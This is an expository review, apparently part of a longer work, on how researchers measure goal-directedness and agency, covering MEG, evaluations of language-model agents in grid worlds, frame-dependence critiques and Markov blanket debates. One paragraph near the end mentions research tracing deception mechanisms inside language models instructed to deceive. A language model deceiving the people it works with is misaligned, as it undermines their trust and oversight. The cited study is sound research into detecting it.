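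MEG can't detect when a goal merely redescribes behaviour that has a plainer description, because it compares the goal only with chance. A high score shows that the behaviour suits the goal well and would be unlikely by luck. Orseau and colleagues' test does compare the goal with plainer descriptions, but only those the observer supplies. If the observer had included a device that could smell the magenta balloon, that description might have predicted the straight journey as well as the agent description did.

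Comparing a system with chance spares researchers from deciding which reflexes to include or how to weight them, so two researchers who choose the same environment and target should get the same number. The best compromise may be to report comparisons with both chance and reflexes. Suppose a system beats chance by a wide margin but a good set of reflexes by only a small one. The system is effective, but an observer gains little by crediting it with a goal.

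### Measures since 2024

Several researchers have kept the predictive idea while looking for something easier to calculate. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, imagine different ways in which a policy might have arisen. One is to choose a policy at random. Another is to choose a reward function at random and then take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

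P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy).

They train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and convert its output probability into the ratio. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, since policies that came from a reward tended to keep moving and to reach states with more options. They also compared policies for sparse rewards, which occur in only a few places, with policies for rewards spread everywhere, because a sparse reward should require more foresight.

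They then applied this second comparison to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on a single random token in each sequence and others on every token, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. On models trained with a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier ranked the one-token models as sparsest, followed by the ten-token models and then those trained on every token. The classifier clearly detected a lasting effect of the training method, but it is much less clear that training on fewer tokens makes a language model more goal-directed, so this is weak evidence that the classifier measures goal-directedness.

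Low competence can also look like a weak goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. On their scale, 0 is random performance, 1 is full use of those abilities, and a negative score is worse than random. In one task, the model builds a tower from blocks. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. The same mistakes would lower its MEG score. This method requires measuring the relevant abilities separately, and a score above 1 means that those measurements were wrong.

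In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds much like the triangle's. They compared the model's moves with an optimal policy, which raises the same issues as MEG, though they didn't calculate MEG itself. The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

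They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

These detours are informative for a predictive measure. If we assume the model wants only to reach the goal square, we have to treat a step towards the key as a random mistake, but adding a small preference for keys lets us predict it. The better prediction doesn't show whether the model wants keys, has learned that keys usually open something, or is distracted.

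Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model. They trained classifiers on its internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with these maps. Researchers can compare a wrong move with where the model seems to place the goal, and so begin to tell whether the move came from a mistaken belief or a different aim. MacDermott and colleagues have proposed including such evidence in MEG by using utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

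## The sceptical view that goals depend on how the observer describes the system

The odds that the mouse that found its cheese in all of 100 trials was an agent were about 10³⁰ to 1, 26 to 1 or 1 to 1, depending on which rival explanations the observer considered and which words they used for the mouse's movements. Sceptics doubt that a better test would remove this dependence. In their view, attributing a goal to a system is one way of describing it, and other descriptions are always available, whereas a stone has its mass however it is described.

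*Agency in Physics* (2020) applies this view to physics. A physicist might say that if we compress a gas, its temperature rises. By saying "if", the physicist treats the experimenter as free to push the piston or not, although the experimenter's hand obeys physical laws and earlier events made it move. On this account, when we speak of an agent we ignore some of these physical links, so agency depends on how someone describes events as well as on the events themselves.

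### Four properties and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the most general version of the case. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses in order to reach the goal.
2. Nobody can decide whether a system has any of these properties without first making some other choice, such as where to draw the boundary.
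3. Each of these choices is arbitrary, because more than one option is plausible.
4. Being an agent consists in having all four properties, so whether a system is an agent depends on the choices too.

Abel and co-authors call a full set of choices a *reference frame*. They take their list of properties largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two colleagues, but they expect other definitions to lead to the same conclusion.

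They support the middle steps one property at a time. For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on the activity. In a more technical example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network, and which policy is optimal can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

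To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Most people would say that the bird starts its own movement but the wall doesn't. To make this precise, they use Kenton and colleagues' causal method, which finds different agents depending on which variables the model contains.

A familiar problem with goals is that one can always be found to fit a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to want 20°, and a rock could be said to want to convince everybody that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, an observer has to bring in a principle from outside, such as a preference for simple goals. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the observer. Suppose a mouse follows a fixed rule that sends it left when it smells cheese on the left and right otherwise. Its movements change with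 what it smells, but the rule never changes, so the mouse is adaptive only if the observer counts changes in its movements.

It seems right that observers must make these choices, but the claim that the choices are arbitrary needs more support. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain. If that works, there are reasons to prefer some frames to others.

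The argument's conclusion is also broader than its examples support. For the source of action, the paper claims only that in *some* cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers. A person who plans a holiday, loses their passport and makes a new plan would probably count as an agent in any frame anyone would seriously use. Even if each of the four properties depends on the frame, whether the system is an agent can stay the same in every frame. For example, if the only boundary that gives a system a goal also leaves it nothing to adapt to, it isn't an agent in any frame. The paper doesn't formally define a frame or give a proof, and describes both as next steps.

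### What someone must settle before each test

Abel and co-authors discuss agency in general, but the formal tests all need choices of this kind.

| Test | What someone must settle first | An example of two options |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Where the boundary runs | The thermostat alone, or with its heater |
| Adaptation | Which variables to include, and which are mechanisms | The cheese's position as something the mouse sees, or as a lasting feature of its world |
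| Agents and devices | Which reflexes and goals to compare, and their starting weights | Moves described as left and right, or as towards and away |
| MEG | Which variables are decisions, and which may be targets | Getting the cheese, or ending up on the right |

(Whether the boundaries in the top row exist in nature or only in models is a dispute of its own.)

A small robot shows how much the choice of boundary can matter. A piece of cheese is on its left or right with equal probability. The robot's controller detects the cheese and always commands the wheels to move towards it, but a faulty part between the controller and the wheels randomly reverses the command 40% of the time. The robot therefore gets the cheese 60% of the time.

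| Boundary | What counts as the decision | How often it favours the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the whole robot | The movement of the wheels | 60% | 0.02 |
| Around the controller | The command | 100% | 0.69 |

Both rows describe the same robot making the same movements. If the boundary is drawn around the whole robot, the best forecast is a 60% chance that it heads for the cheese, barely better than a coin toss. Drawing the boundary around the controller puts the faulty part in the surroundings, like the ice under the mouse. The only optimal policy is then to command "towards the cheese" every time, so that policy gets the maximum score for a system with two options.

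Both boundaries are legitimate. Someone who wants to know how reliably the robot fetches cheese should use the top row. An engineer about to replace the faulty part should use the bottom row, because the robot will then get the cheese every time.

### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise particular measures, including MEG. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Several of their examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, so we can check them against the definition of MEG.

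Suppose first that there is no cheese in the grid. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard wrongly infer from this that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so the mouse scores 0 whatever it does.

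In a footnote, they reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal because none of them provides any evidence of the goal. The example does show that MEG can miss a goal, which is a different weakness from finding goals everywhere. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid is looking for cheese in the ordinary sense, and MEG can't detect that.

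A stone in the mouse's place could not move. If the stone has only one option, the maximum score is ln 1, or 0. If a modeller gives it two imaginary moves that have no effect, MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about influence again gives 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may deal with this case.

In their third example, the mouse returns, but the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the model records only whether the mouse falls in, every policy has the same result and the score is 0. If the model also records the side from which the mouse falls, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for falling in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the outcomes are modelled. But the two scores concern different goals, and neither model implies that the mouse is trying to reach the black hole.

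### How finely to specify a goal

A harder problem is how much detail to put into the goal. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want that now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how anyone can tell which of two goals a system is pursuing when one is a list of conditions and the other is the same list with one more condition.

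MEG often can't distinguish between two descriptions of a goal. If all the cheese in the grid is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" reward the same events, so every policy gets the same score for both. An experimenter can separate the two goals by making half of the pieces mozzarella and letting the mouse smell the difference. A mouse that always goes to the cheese still scores 0.69 for cheese, but only 0.35 for cheddar, because a desire for cheddar doesn't help predict what the mouse does in the mozzarella trials.

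However, this separates only the goals that somebody thought to separate, and there are always more. Some goals can't be separated by any experiment. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs are about the same state of the world. Likewise, the same jars would satisfy someone who wanted seven biscuits and someone who wanted a number of biscuits whose square is 49. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't represent this difference.

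When the utility function is unknown, a more detailed list of outcomes also makes high scores easier to get. If the outcomes distinguish cheddar from mozzarella, every goal stated in terms of cheese is still available, along with new ones, so the best score may rise and cannot fall. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as one possible remedy. This would favour the goal of getting any cheese over the goal of getting only cheddar, but somebody would have to choose the language in which to measure complexity.

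This objection stands. "The mouse wants cheese" is best understood as shorthand for a group of goals that the evidence so far doesn't distinguish.

### Two mice in one grid

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation has two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. The mice choose their moves simultaneously, each smelling the cheese and observing the other's decision. Each decision therefore depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal graph, so multiplying along the arrows no longer gives the overall probabilities. If the mice are competing, one that sees its rival head away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists look for an equilibrium in such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes intractable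 once agents influence each other.

Part of the difficulty comes from the set-up, because a mouse can't observe a decision its rival hasn't made yet. If each mouse sees the other's previous move instead, the loop disappears. MEG also doesn't require an equilibrium, because it scores a policy that a mouse already has. A researcher can hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat that mouse as part of the surroundings and score the other. A bluff that reliably lures the rival away would then raise the score, because the calculation includes later steps.

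The amount of computation required remains a problem, as it does for MEG in any large environment. The score also depends on the other agents present, so the same bluffing policy might score close to zero against a rival that is never fooled.

Rajcic and Søgaard still accept these measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. For safety work, they would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the agents have.

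### Patterns that are there to find

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, had already tried to explain how a pattern can depend on a point of view and still be real. His first example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, but random noise has changed a few of them. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer, unless there is so much noise that the list becomes too long. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

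MEG measures something very similar. A plain list of 100 choices by the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time takes 100 bits. If the friend knows where the cheese was, a code designed for a mouse that wants cheese and errs 20% of the time takes about 72 bits on average. The saving of 28 bits is about 19 nats, 100 times the mouse's MEG of 0.19.

The main difference is that MEG doesn't count the information needed to state the goal. If it did, the utility function invented for the two-button machine would not shorten the description of the machine's behaviour, because stating the function means listing the presses.

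Dennett also describes the criterion in terms of betting. In his example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors, and both can get rich. He says people have got rich by selling the patterns of astrology, but nobody has by betting on them. An observer can therefore choose among the patterns that exist but can't create one by deciding to see it.

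Dennett concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well overall, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his wrong prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs, and that the choice would then be "up to the observer".

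*Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, an online essay, accepts that agency is subjective but points out that this doesn't explain why people mostly agree that humans are agents and rocks aren't. The title refers to crab-like bodies, which evolved separately in several lineages. Once biologists know that the lineages are distinct, they still have to explain why the animals look alike. Similarly, if agency depends on the observer, we still have to explain why observers agree. The essay's explanation is that many of them find it useful to recognise the same structure in the world. A reader adds that people once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and heat turned out not to be subjective. Biases that human observers share could explain some of their agreement, but probably not the success of their predictions.

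### Velocity, temperature and goals

A test for goals can depend on how a researcher describes the system and still have a definite result once that description is fixed. Velocity similarly depends on the frame of reference, so a passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Once a researcher has fixed the boundary, the decisions and the targets, the MEG of a policy is determined. The check in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* likewise starts from a given system and a given decision problem. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to chosen variables and time horizons, and compares systems only when those choices match.

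Physicists also have exact rules for translating between frames. Halvorson (2023), in *Invariance and ontology in relativistic physics*, relies on such rules when he argues against philosophers who hold that only what is the same in every frame is real. Three lights may form an equilateral triangle for one observer but not for another moving past them. Both descriptions are correct, and a rule translates one complete description into the other, much as a formula converts the freezing point of water from 0° Celsius to 32° Fahrenheit.

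Abel and co-authors give no such rule for agency. There is one for the cheese-seeking robot, because anyone who knows how the controller behaves and how often the faulty part reverses its commands can calculate both scores. For most systems, a researcher would have to start again from a full model.

The philosopher Donald Davidson had also used temperature scales, to argue that different interpretations of a person can describe the same reality. Dennett thinks this analogy is flawed, because Celsius and Fahrenheit never disagree about what will happen, whereas Brown and Jones do. Descriptions of goals seem to differ in both ways. The robot's two scores are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, because they are consistent with exactly the same movements. But "it wants cheese" and "it wants cheddar" lead to different predictions about how it will respond to its first piece of mozzarella, so an experiment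 can favour one of them.

The sceptics have therefore shown that "this system has a goal" is incomplete unless it specifies how the system is described. Anyone who reports a score should also report the boundary, the decisions, the possible targets and the rival explanations, and preferably choose them before looking at the behaviour. But this doesn't imply that every description is equally good, or that an observer can get any answer they like once the description is fixed. If MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, then a low score for one target doesn't contradict a high score for another.

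A score that is objective within a frame still doesn't settle whether the goal is the system's own. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that MEG can show that behaviour fits some goal without showing that the goal belongs to the agent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes this gap using Davidson's distinction between a reason that makes sense of an action and the reason that caused it. If someone instructs a language model to deceive, experimenters may be able to trace the mechanism inside the model that produces the deception, but the objective came from the instruction. None of the experimental designs tested in that paper could show that a deceptive objective had originated in the model.

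## Whether a Markov blanket separates agents from other things

A rock fails the causal test, and a mouse that moves at random gets a MEG of zero. It is less clear what would fail the free-energy test, which starts from the Markov blanket, the statistical boundary around a system. Some critics say hardly anything has the kind of blanket the theory needs. Others say nearly everything has one, in which case finding a blanket would be no evidence of agency.

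### Two definitions that come apart

In 2013, Friston defined the blanket as a boundary that separates internal from external states so that neither directly influences the other. Later papers used a statistical definition, in which the internal states give no further information about the external states once the boundary's present values are known. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither condition implies the other.

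A simple example shows why the wiring isn't enough. Suppose a lamp in a window turns on or off at random every minute. One person indoors and another outdoors each write down what it showed a minute ago, and they never communicate. Their notes always match, so someone who already knows what the lamp shows now can still learn the outdoor note by reading the indoor one. This is because both notes record the lamp's earlier state, which its present state doesn't reveal.

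Biehl and colleagues' counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each drifts back towards zero while noise disturbs it, and every permitted influence between variables has a strength of −2/3. The internal and external variables don't influence each other directly, but in the long-run distribution they have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are held fixed. In the converse example, the internal and external variables do influence each other directly, with strengths chosen so that this correlation is exactly zero.

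Biehl and colleagues also challenged the inference from having a blanket to having beliefs. According to the 2013 argument, each internal state encodes a belief about the outside, the system moves so as to lower the free energy of this belief, and the belief ends up correct. They found systems with both kinds of blanket for which no assignment of beliefs to internal states fits the motion. In other systems a suitable assignment exists, but the beliefs can be arbitrarily wrong. The original proof showed that the error doesn't change as the internal states move, but this doesn't establish the proof's conclusion that the error is at its minimum of zero, because a constant error could have any value.

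Newer versions of the theory attach the belief to the most likely internal state for each boundary state. Biehl and colleagues accept that this avoids their counterexamples. But the boundary alone determines which internal state is most likely, so the inside can't hold more information about the world than the boundary does. In the weather example, the relay carries no information about the weather beyond what the sensor reading already shows, so it is unclear why we should say the inside holds the belief.

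In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an early version of the critique, saying that some of its points "are correct and none confound the FEP". They agreed that neither condition implies the other, admitted that early papers had not made this explicit, and restricted the principle to systems that meet both. These concessions settled the main mathematical point in the critics' favour. They also mean that a system can fail this version of the test, since it can have the right wiring and still lack a blanket.

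The reply also identifies what separates wiring from independence. Think again of the marble in a shaken bowl. If someone stirs the bowl as well, the marble circles as it rolls towards the bottom. Physicists call the circling part *solenoidal* flow, and it is typical of systems that stay out of equilibrium, as living things do. For a linear system,

J = (Q − Γ)H,

where J records which states drive which, Γ is the strength of the noise and Q is the circling flow. H has a zero wherever two states are independent given all the others. Without Q, the zeros in J and H fall in the same places, so the wiring does guarantee a blanket. With Q, each entry of J mixes several entries of H, and a missing influence no longer implies independence. Friston and colleagues therefore assume that no circling flow connects the internal and active states with the external and sensory ones.

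### How rare blankets are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet these conditions. They took the simplest candidates, linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly, and found that the conditions hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. When all the noise has unit strength, the dependence left between inside and outside is roughly

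−¼ × (sensory→external × sensory→internal + active→external × active→internal),

where each arrow stands for the strength of an influence. The dependence comes from boundary states that push both sides at once, as the lamp did. It disappears only if these products are zero or happen to cancel.

However, under the same formula, the dependence can be tiny. If every influence in Biehl and colleagues' example had a strength of 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.005 instead of 0.15. Near-blankets are common in these systems when the influences are weak, even though exact blankets are rare.

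The condition on circling flow is harder to meet even approximately, because the unwanted flow is about half as strong as the influences. To remove it, Aguilera and colleagues had to cut the direct links from actions to the outside and from the senses to the inside, and make the remaining links equally strong in both directions. This leaves a chain running from outside to senses to actions to inside. An animal built this way would get information about the world only through its muscles. Real organisms affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them, and Aguilera and colleagues think this asymmetry may be crucial to staying alive.

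Even for systems that meet the conditions, the theory's claims about inference rest on the *average* flow, the average direction of change over every history that could have led to the present boundary state. Any actual system has only one of those histories. In Aguilera and colleagues' simulations, a variable that followed the average flow diverged from the real one, even with very little noise. With weak influences, the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. Some free-energy theorists now claim only that, on average, systems look as if they are performing inference. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, from which we can predict little about what one animal will do next.

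In reply, Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the exact conditions under which the wiring produces a blanket and agreed that it doesn't always do so. But they argued that whether suitable systems are rare depends on what we expect real systems to be like. If interactions are local, as they are between neighbouring cells, each external state shares circling flow with only a few sensory states, and each internal state depends on only a few sensory states. The blanket holds if these two sets of sensory states never overlap.

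If each list had three entries chosen at random, the chance that they don't overlap would be 29% with 10 sensory states, 91% with 100 and 99% with 1,000, so large systems would nearly always have blankets. Real neighbours aren't random, however, and an internal and an external state that face each other across the same patch of membrane are likely to share sensory states. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether realistic models are local in the right way, so although this exchange settled the mathematics, it didn't establish how common blankets are in nature.

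### Histories in place of snapshots

Later work avoids much of this dispute by looking for blankets over whole paths instead of in long-run distributions. If you have the lamp's complete record, you already know what is written in both notes, so reading one tells you nothing new about the other. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain that the right causal connections and independent noise guarantee a blanket over paths. They acknowledge that the same systems generally don't have one in their long-run distribution, as Biehl and colleagues had shown.

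Dividing the boundary into sensory and active states helps keep the inside and outside independent given the boundary. If both sides pushed the same boundary variable, its record would show only their combined push, so learning how hard one side had pushed would reveal something about the other.

The path version can also cover things that grow, move or burn out. But in this version, the blanket adds almost nothing to a description of which parts directly influence which. A system fails the test only if its inside and outside influence each other without going through the boundary, and a modeller can often fix that by counting whatever carries the influence as part of the boundary. The path version therefore repairs the mathematics but makes the test much easier to pass.

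### Finding blankets in data

In 2021, Vicente Raja and colleagues argued that some interesting systems have no blanket, so the free energy principle can't describe them. They also raised the problem of things whose boundaries change, such as candle flames. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepted the logic but denied that such systems lack blankets. He cited a proof that the chance of finding a blanket approaches 100% as a system grows. The proof uses "soft" blankets, which may leak a little. It measures the leakage with an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and shrinks as the system grows. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) likewise concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. This defence led to the opposite worry, that if blankets are so common, having one can't be what distinguishes a mouse from a mountain.

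Beck and Ramstead say that a Markov blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". In a grid where each point affects its neighbours, every point has a blanket at every moment, and the number of blankets grows rapidly with the size of the grid. Another criterion is needed to pick out the blankets that surround recognisable objects. Beck and Ramstead use simplicity, looking for the division that gives the most compact account of how the whole system moves.

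Beck and Ramstead's algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time. It labels each element as object, boundary or environment, and the label can change from moment to moment. It also summarises each group with a few hidden variables. In the equations, the object's variables and the environment's variables can't affect each other directly, and an element can't switch from object to environment without first joining the boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels, the hidden variables and the rules of motion until the estimates stop improving. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run that best balanced fit against complexity.

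They tried it on four simulated systems.

- **Newton's cradle**, five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum. The most common solution labelled the swinging balls as the object and the balls at rest as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly sped up in a collision, so most of the time it had no members. In another common solution, the resting balls were the boundary between a left-hand and a right-hand group. An older method that assumed fixed boundaries always picked the middle ball, however the balls were moving.
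- **A burning fuse**, with temperature, fuel and oxygen supply measured at 200 places along it. The flame was the object and its front and back edges were the boundary. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs instead labelled the burned section as the object, but these scored worse.
- **The Lorenz attractor**, a chaotic path that loops around one centre for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm labelled the path as object near one centre, environment near the other and boundary while crossing.
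- **A simulated cell**, in which a soup of particles forms something like a nucleus and a membrane. The model allowed for 11 objects and found five: the early disorder, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

The fuse is a good answer to Raja and colleagues, because the flame keeps its identity while the material in it changes. The Lorenz result is more troubling for using the method to find agents, because the system has only one moving point. The "object" and "environment" are two phases of that point's motion, and nothing determines which is which. Even in the fuse, the hidden variable that tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the flame's own variable mainly tracked heat. In these tests, the method found objects and phases. None of the first three systems contains anything most people would call an agent, and Beck and Ramstead claim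 only that good labels help with prediction and compression.

### The blanket of a cup

In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) extends the algorithm to product design, using it to find what kind of surface an object needs, given measurements and requirements such as how hot the outside may get. His version lowers the score of any division that fails the requirements, and increases the penalty for as long as the failure continues. He tests it on simulated cups, with seven measurements at each of 30 points up the side.

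In one test, Possati made all 30 points nearly identical, so the measurements gave no reason to prefer one boundary over another. The algorithm put six points in the boundary when given the requirements for an espresso cup and three when given those for a travel mug, with the same result in all five runs of each. In another test, he raised the target temperature for the outside of a teacup in steps from 25 °C to 80 °C. The boundary had two points at every step below 80 °C and 11 at 80 °C.

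Possati presents the simulations as an illustration of his theory, not as evidence about real cups. They give a clear example in which the data are fixed and somebody's purpose determines the boundary. A designer may want this, but it is awkward for a test of agency, because the designer had the purpose before the algorithm found anything.

He avoids calling the cup an agent by classing it as *inert*, which in Friston's typology means that it has no active states. He says the models belong to the designer. Free-energy theorists usually answer in a similar way when critics accuse them of finding agents everywhere. They say that many things have blankets, but only some particles look like agents. Yet it isn't obvious that the cup is inert. Coffee warms the inner face of the wall, which warms the outer face, which warms the hand. By the wiring definition, the inner face seems to be an active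 state, because the inside drives it and it affects the outside. So people's certainty that a cup does nothing doesn't seem to come from the wiring.

### A governor that predicts its engine

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two weights on hinged arms. If it runs too fast, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and if it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Philosophers have often used the governor as an example of skilful control without internal representation.

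In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg (2020) redescribed the governor's behavior as active inference. They wrote a model of the engine for the governor and derived equations in which the governor "perceives" and "acts" by reducing errors in its predictions. They concluded that the model exists only in the observer's description. They argued that if nearly any system can be described this way, then being able to describe a brain this way explains little about the brain. They still thought the mathematics could be useful for building models.

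The governor is a clear case of redescription. Ordinary mechanics is enough to predict how the arms will move, and describing the governor as making predictions doesn't help us predict anything more. The governor would also fail, like the thermostat wired to an air conditioner, if someone reversed the linkage so that the valve opened as the arms swung out. The engine would then run faster and faster.

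Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, deal with the governor by distinguishing *being* a model from *having* one. The governor is a model of its engine in the sense that an observer can read the engine's speed from the angle of its arms. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model. They suggest crediting a system with having a model if doing so yields new, testable predictions, and they think the distinction is a matter of degree.

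This rule is sensible and close to Dennett's, but it separates agents from other things by comparing predictions, so it makes little use of the Markov blanket.

### A tool or a boundary in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Baltieri (2022) trace much of the confusion to two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A *Pearl blanket* is a set of variables in a model that is enough to predict another variable. It is named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the idea for efficient reasoning with probabilities. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the edge of a cell or an animal. They object that authors find a Pearl blanket in a model and then draw conclusions that would follow only from a Friston blanket.

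A Pearl blanket can easily change when the modeller adds a variable, even if the physical device stays the same. In the original model of the heater switch, the sensor reading is enough to make the switch independent of the weather. If the modeller adds a battery that affects both the sensor and the switch, the reading is no longer enough, because a low reading could mean cold weather or a weak battery, and a weak battery also affects the switch. The blanket then has to include both the reading and the battery.

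Seth and colleagues agree that confusing the two uses is dangerous but doubt that the division between them is sharp. A researcher might start with a blanket as a convenience, then add details about how a membrane builds itself or how an animal moves, until the model makes specific claims about a real boundary. This seems to describe good research. But the evidence that the boundary is real then comes from the biological details, which raises Bruineberg and colleagues' question of what the blanket adds.

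### Things that have to keep themselves going

Enactive theorists, who see minds as arising from how living bodies sustain themselves, think the Markov blanket leaves out this self-maintenance, which they consider most important. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and it falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing itself. Some events are therefore good or bad for the cell whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat, in contrast, doesn't need its room to stay warm in order to keep existing.

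López-Díaz and Gershenson develop this objection in *A Matter of Time* (2026). They point out that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all have stable or recurring behaviour, though for different reasons. Free-energy descriptions may fit all of them, but can't by themselves show which ones produce their own boundaries. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave makes the related argument that living things are inherently unstable and must keep rebuilding themselves, whereas the free energy principle is a theory of things that stay the same.

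López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions that people often confuse. *Autonomy* means a system regenerates the structures that sustain it. *Goal-directedness* means it tends to preserve the conditions for its survival. *Agency* also requires that something inside the system anticipates the future and uses this to change how the system interacts with its surroundings. *Open-endedness* means the system can create new kinds of sensing and acting, beyond choosing among those it already has.

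One proposed test for anticipation measures whether a system's internal state helps predict what is coming, and whether interfering with that state changes what the system does. Both are needed because a state that only predicts might merely be correlated with what is coming, while one that only affects behavior might be part of ordinary feedback. Under this theory, polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce are not agents, because nothing suggests that they act on an internal forecast. But the measures are provisional, and nobody has yet used the full set to sort real systems.

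In *The Problem of Meaning*, Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese (2022) think it is too early to declare the two approaches incompatible, and argue that the free-energy principle may still be able to model autonomy. They consider the objections that living things depend on their histories in ways a free-energy minimiser does not, and that an agent regulates its interactions with the world but the world does not regulate them in return. The path version helps with the first objection because it no longer needs a fixed long-run pattern. Beck and Ramstead's flame also shows that a blanket can survive a complete change of material. But their algorithm would treat a flame and a living cell in the same way, so a method that can describe self-maintenance may still be unable to detect it.

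Requiring self-maintenance as well would make the test much stricter, perhaps too strict for some purposes. A chess program doesn't repair its computer or die if it loses, so it has no goals of its own in the enactive sense. But it still picks moves that help it win, so someone who wants to predict its behaviour has good reason to treat it as having goals. An enactive theorist would deny that it has them, but the two needn't disagree about anything the program does.

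### A method that cannot be wrong

Friston and his collaborators also answer critics by pointing out that observations can test only the models built with the principle, not the principle itself. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes the principle as a method that applies to "things", which the theorists define by stipulation as having blankets, sparse connections and a suitable division into parts. Ramstead agrees with Raja and colleagues that the principle is fundamentally a way of modelling. If so, it would be no more a flaw that observations cannot refute the principle than that they cannot refute calculus.

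This is a fair defence of the mathematics. But if the principle is only a method, being able to apply it to a system isn't evidence that the system is an agent. The defence is also hard to reconcile with claims that the blanket explains what makes living things special.

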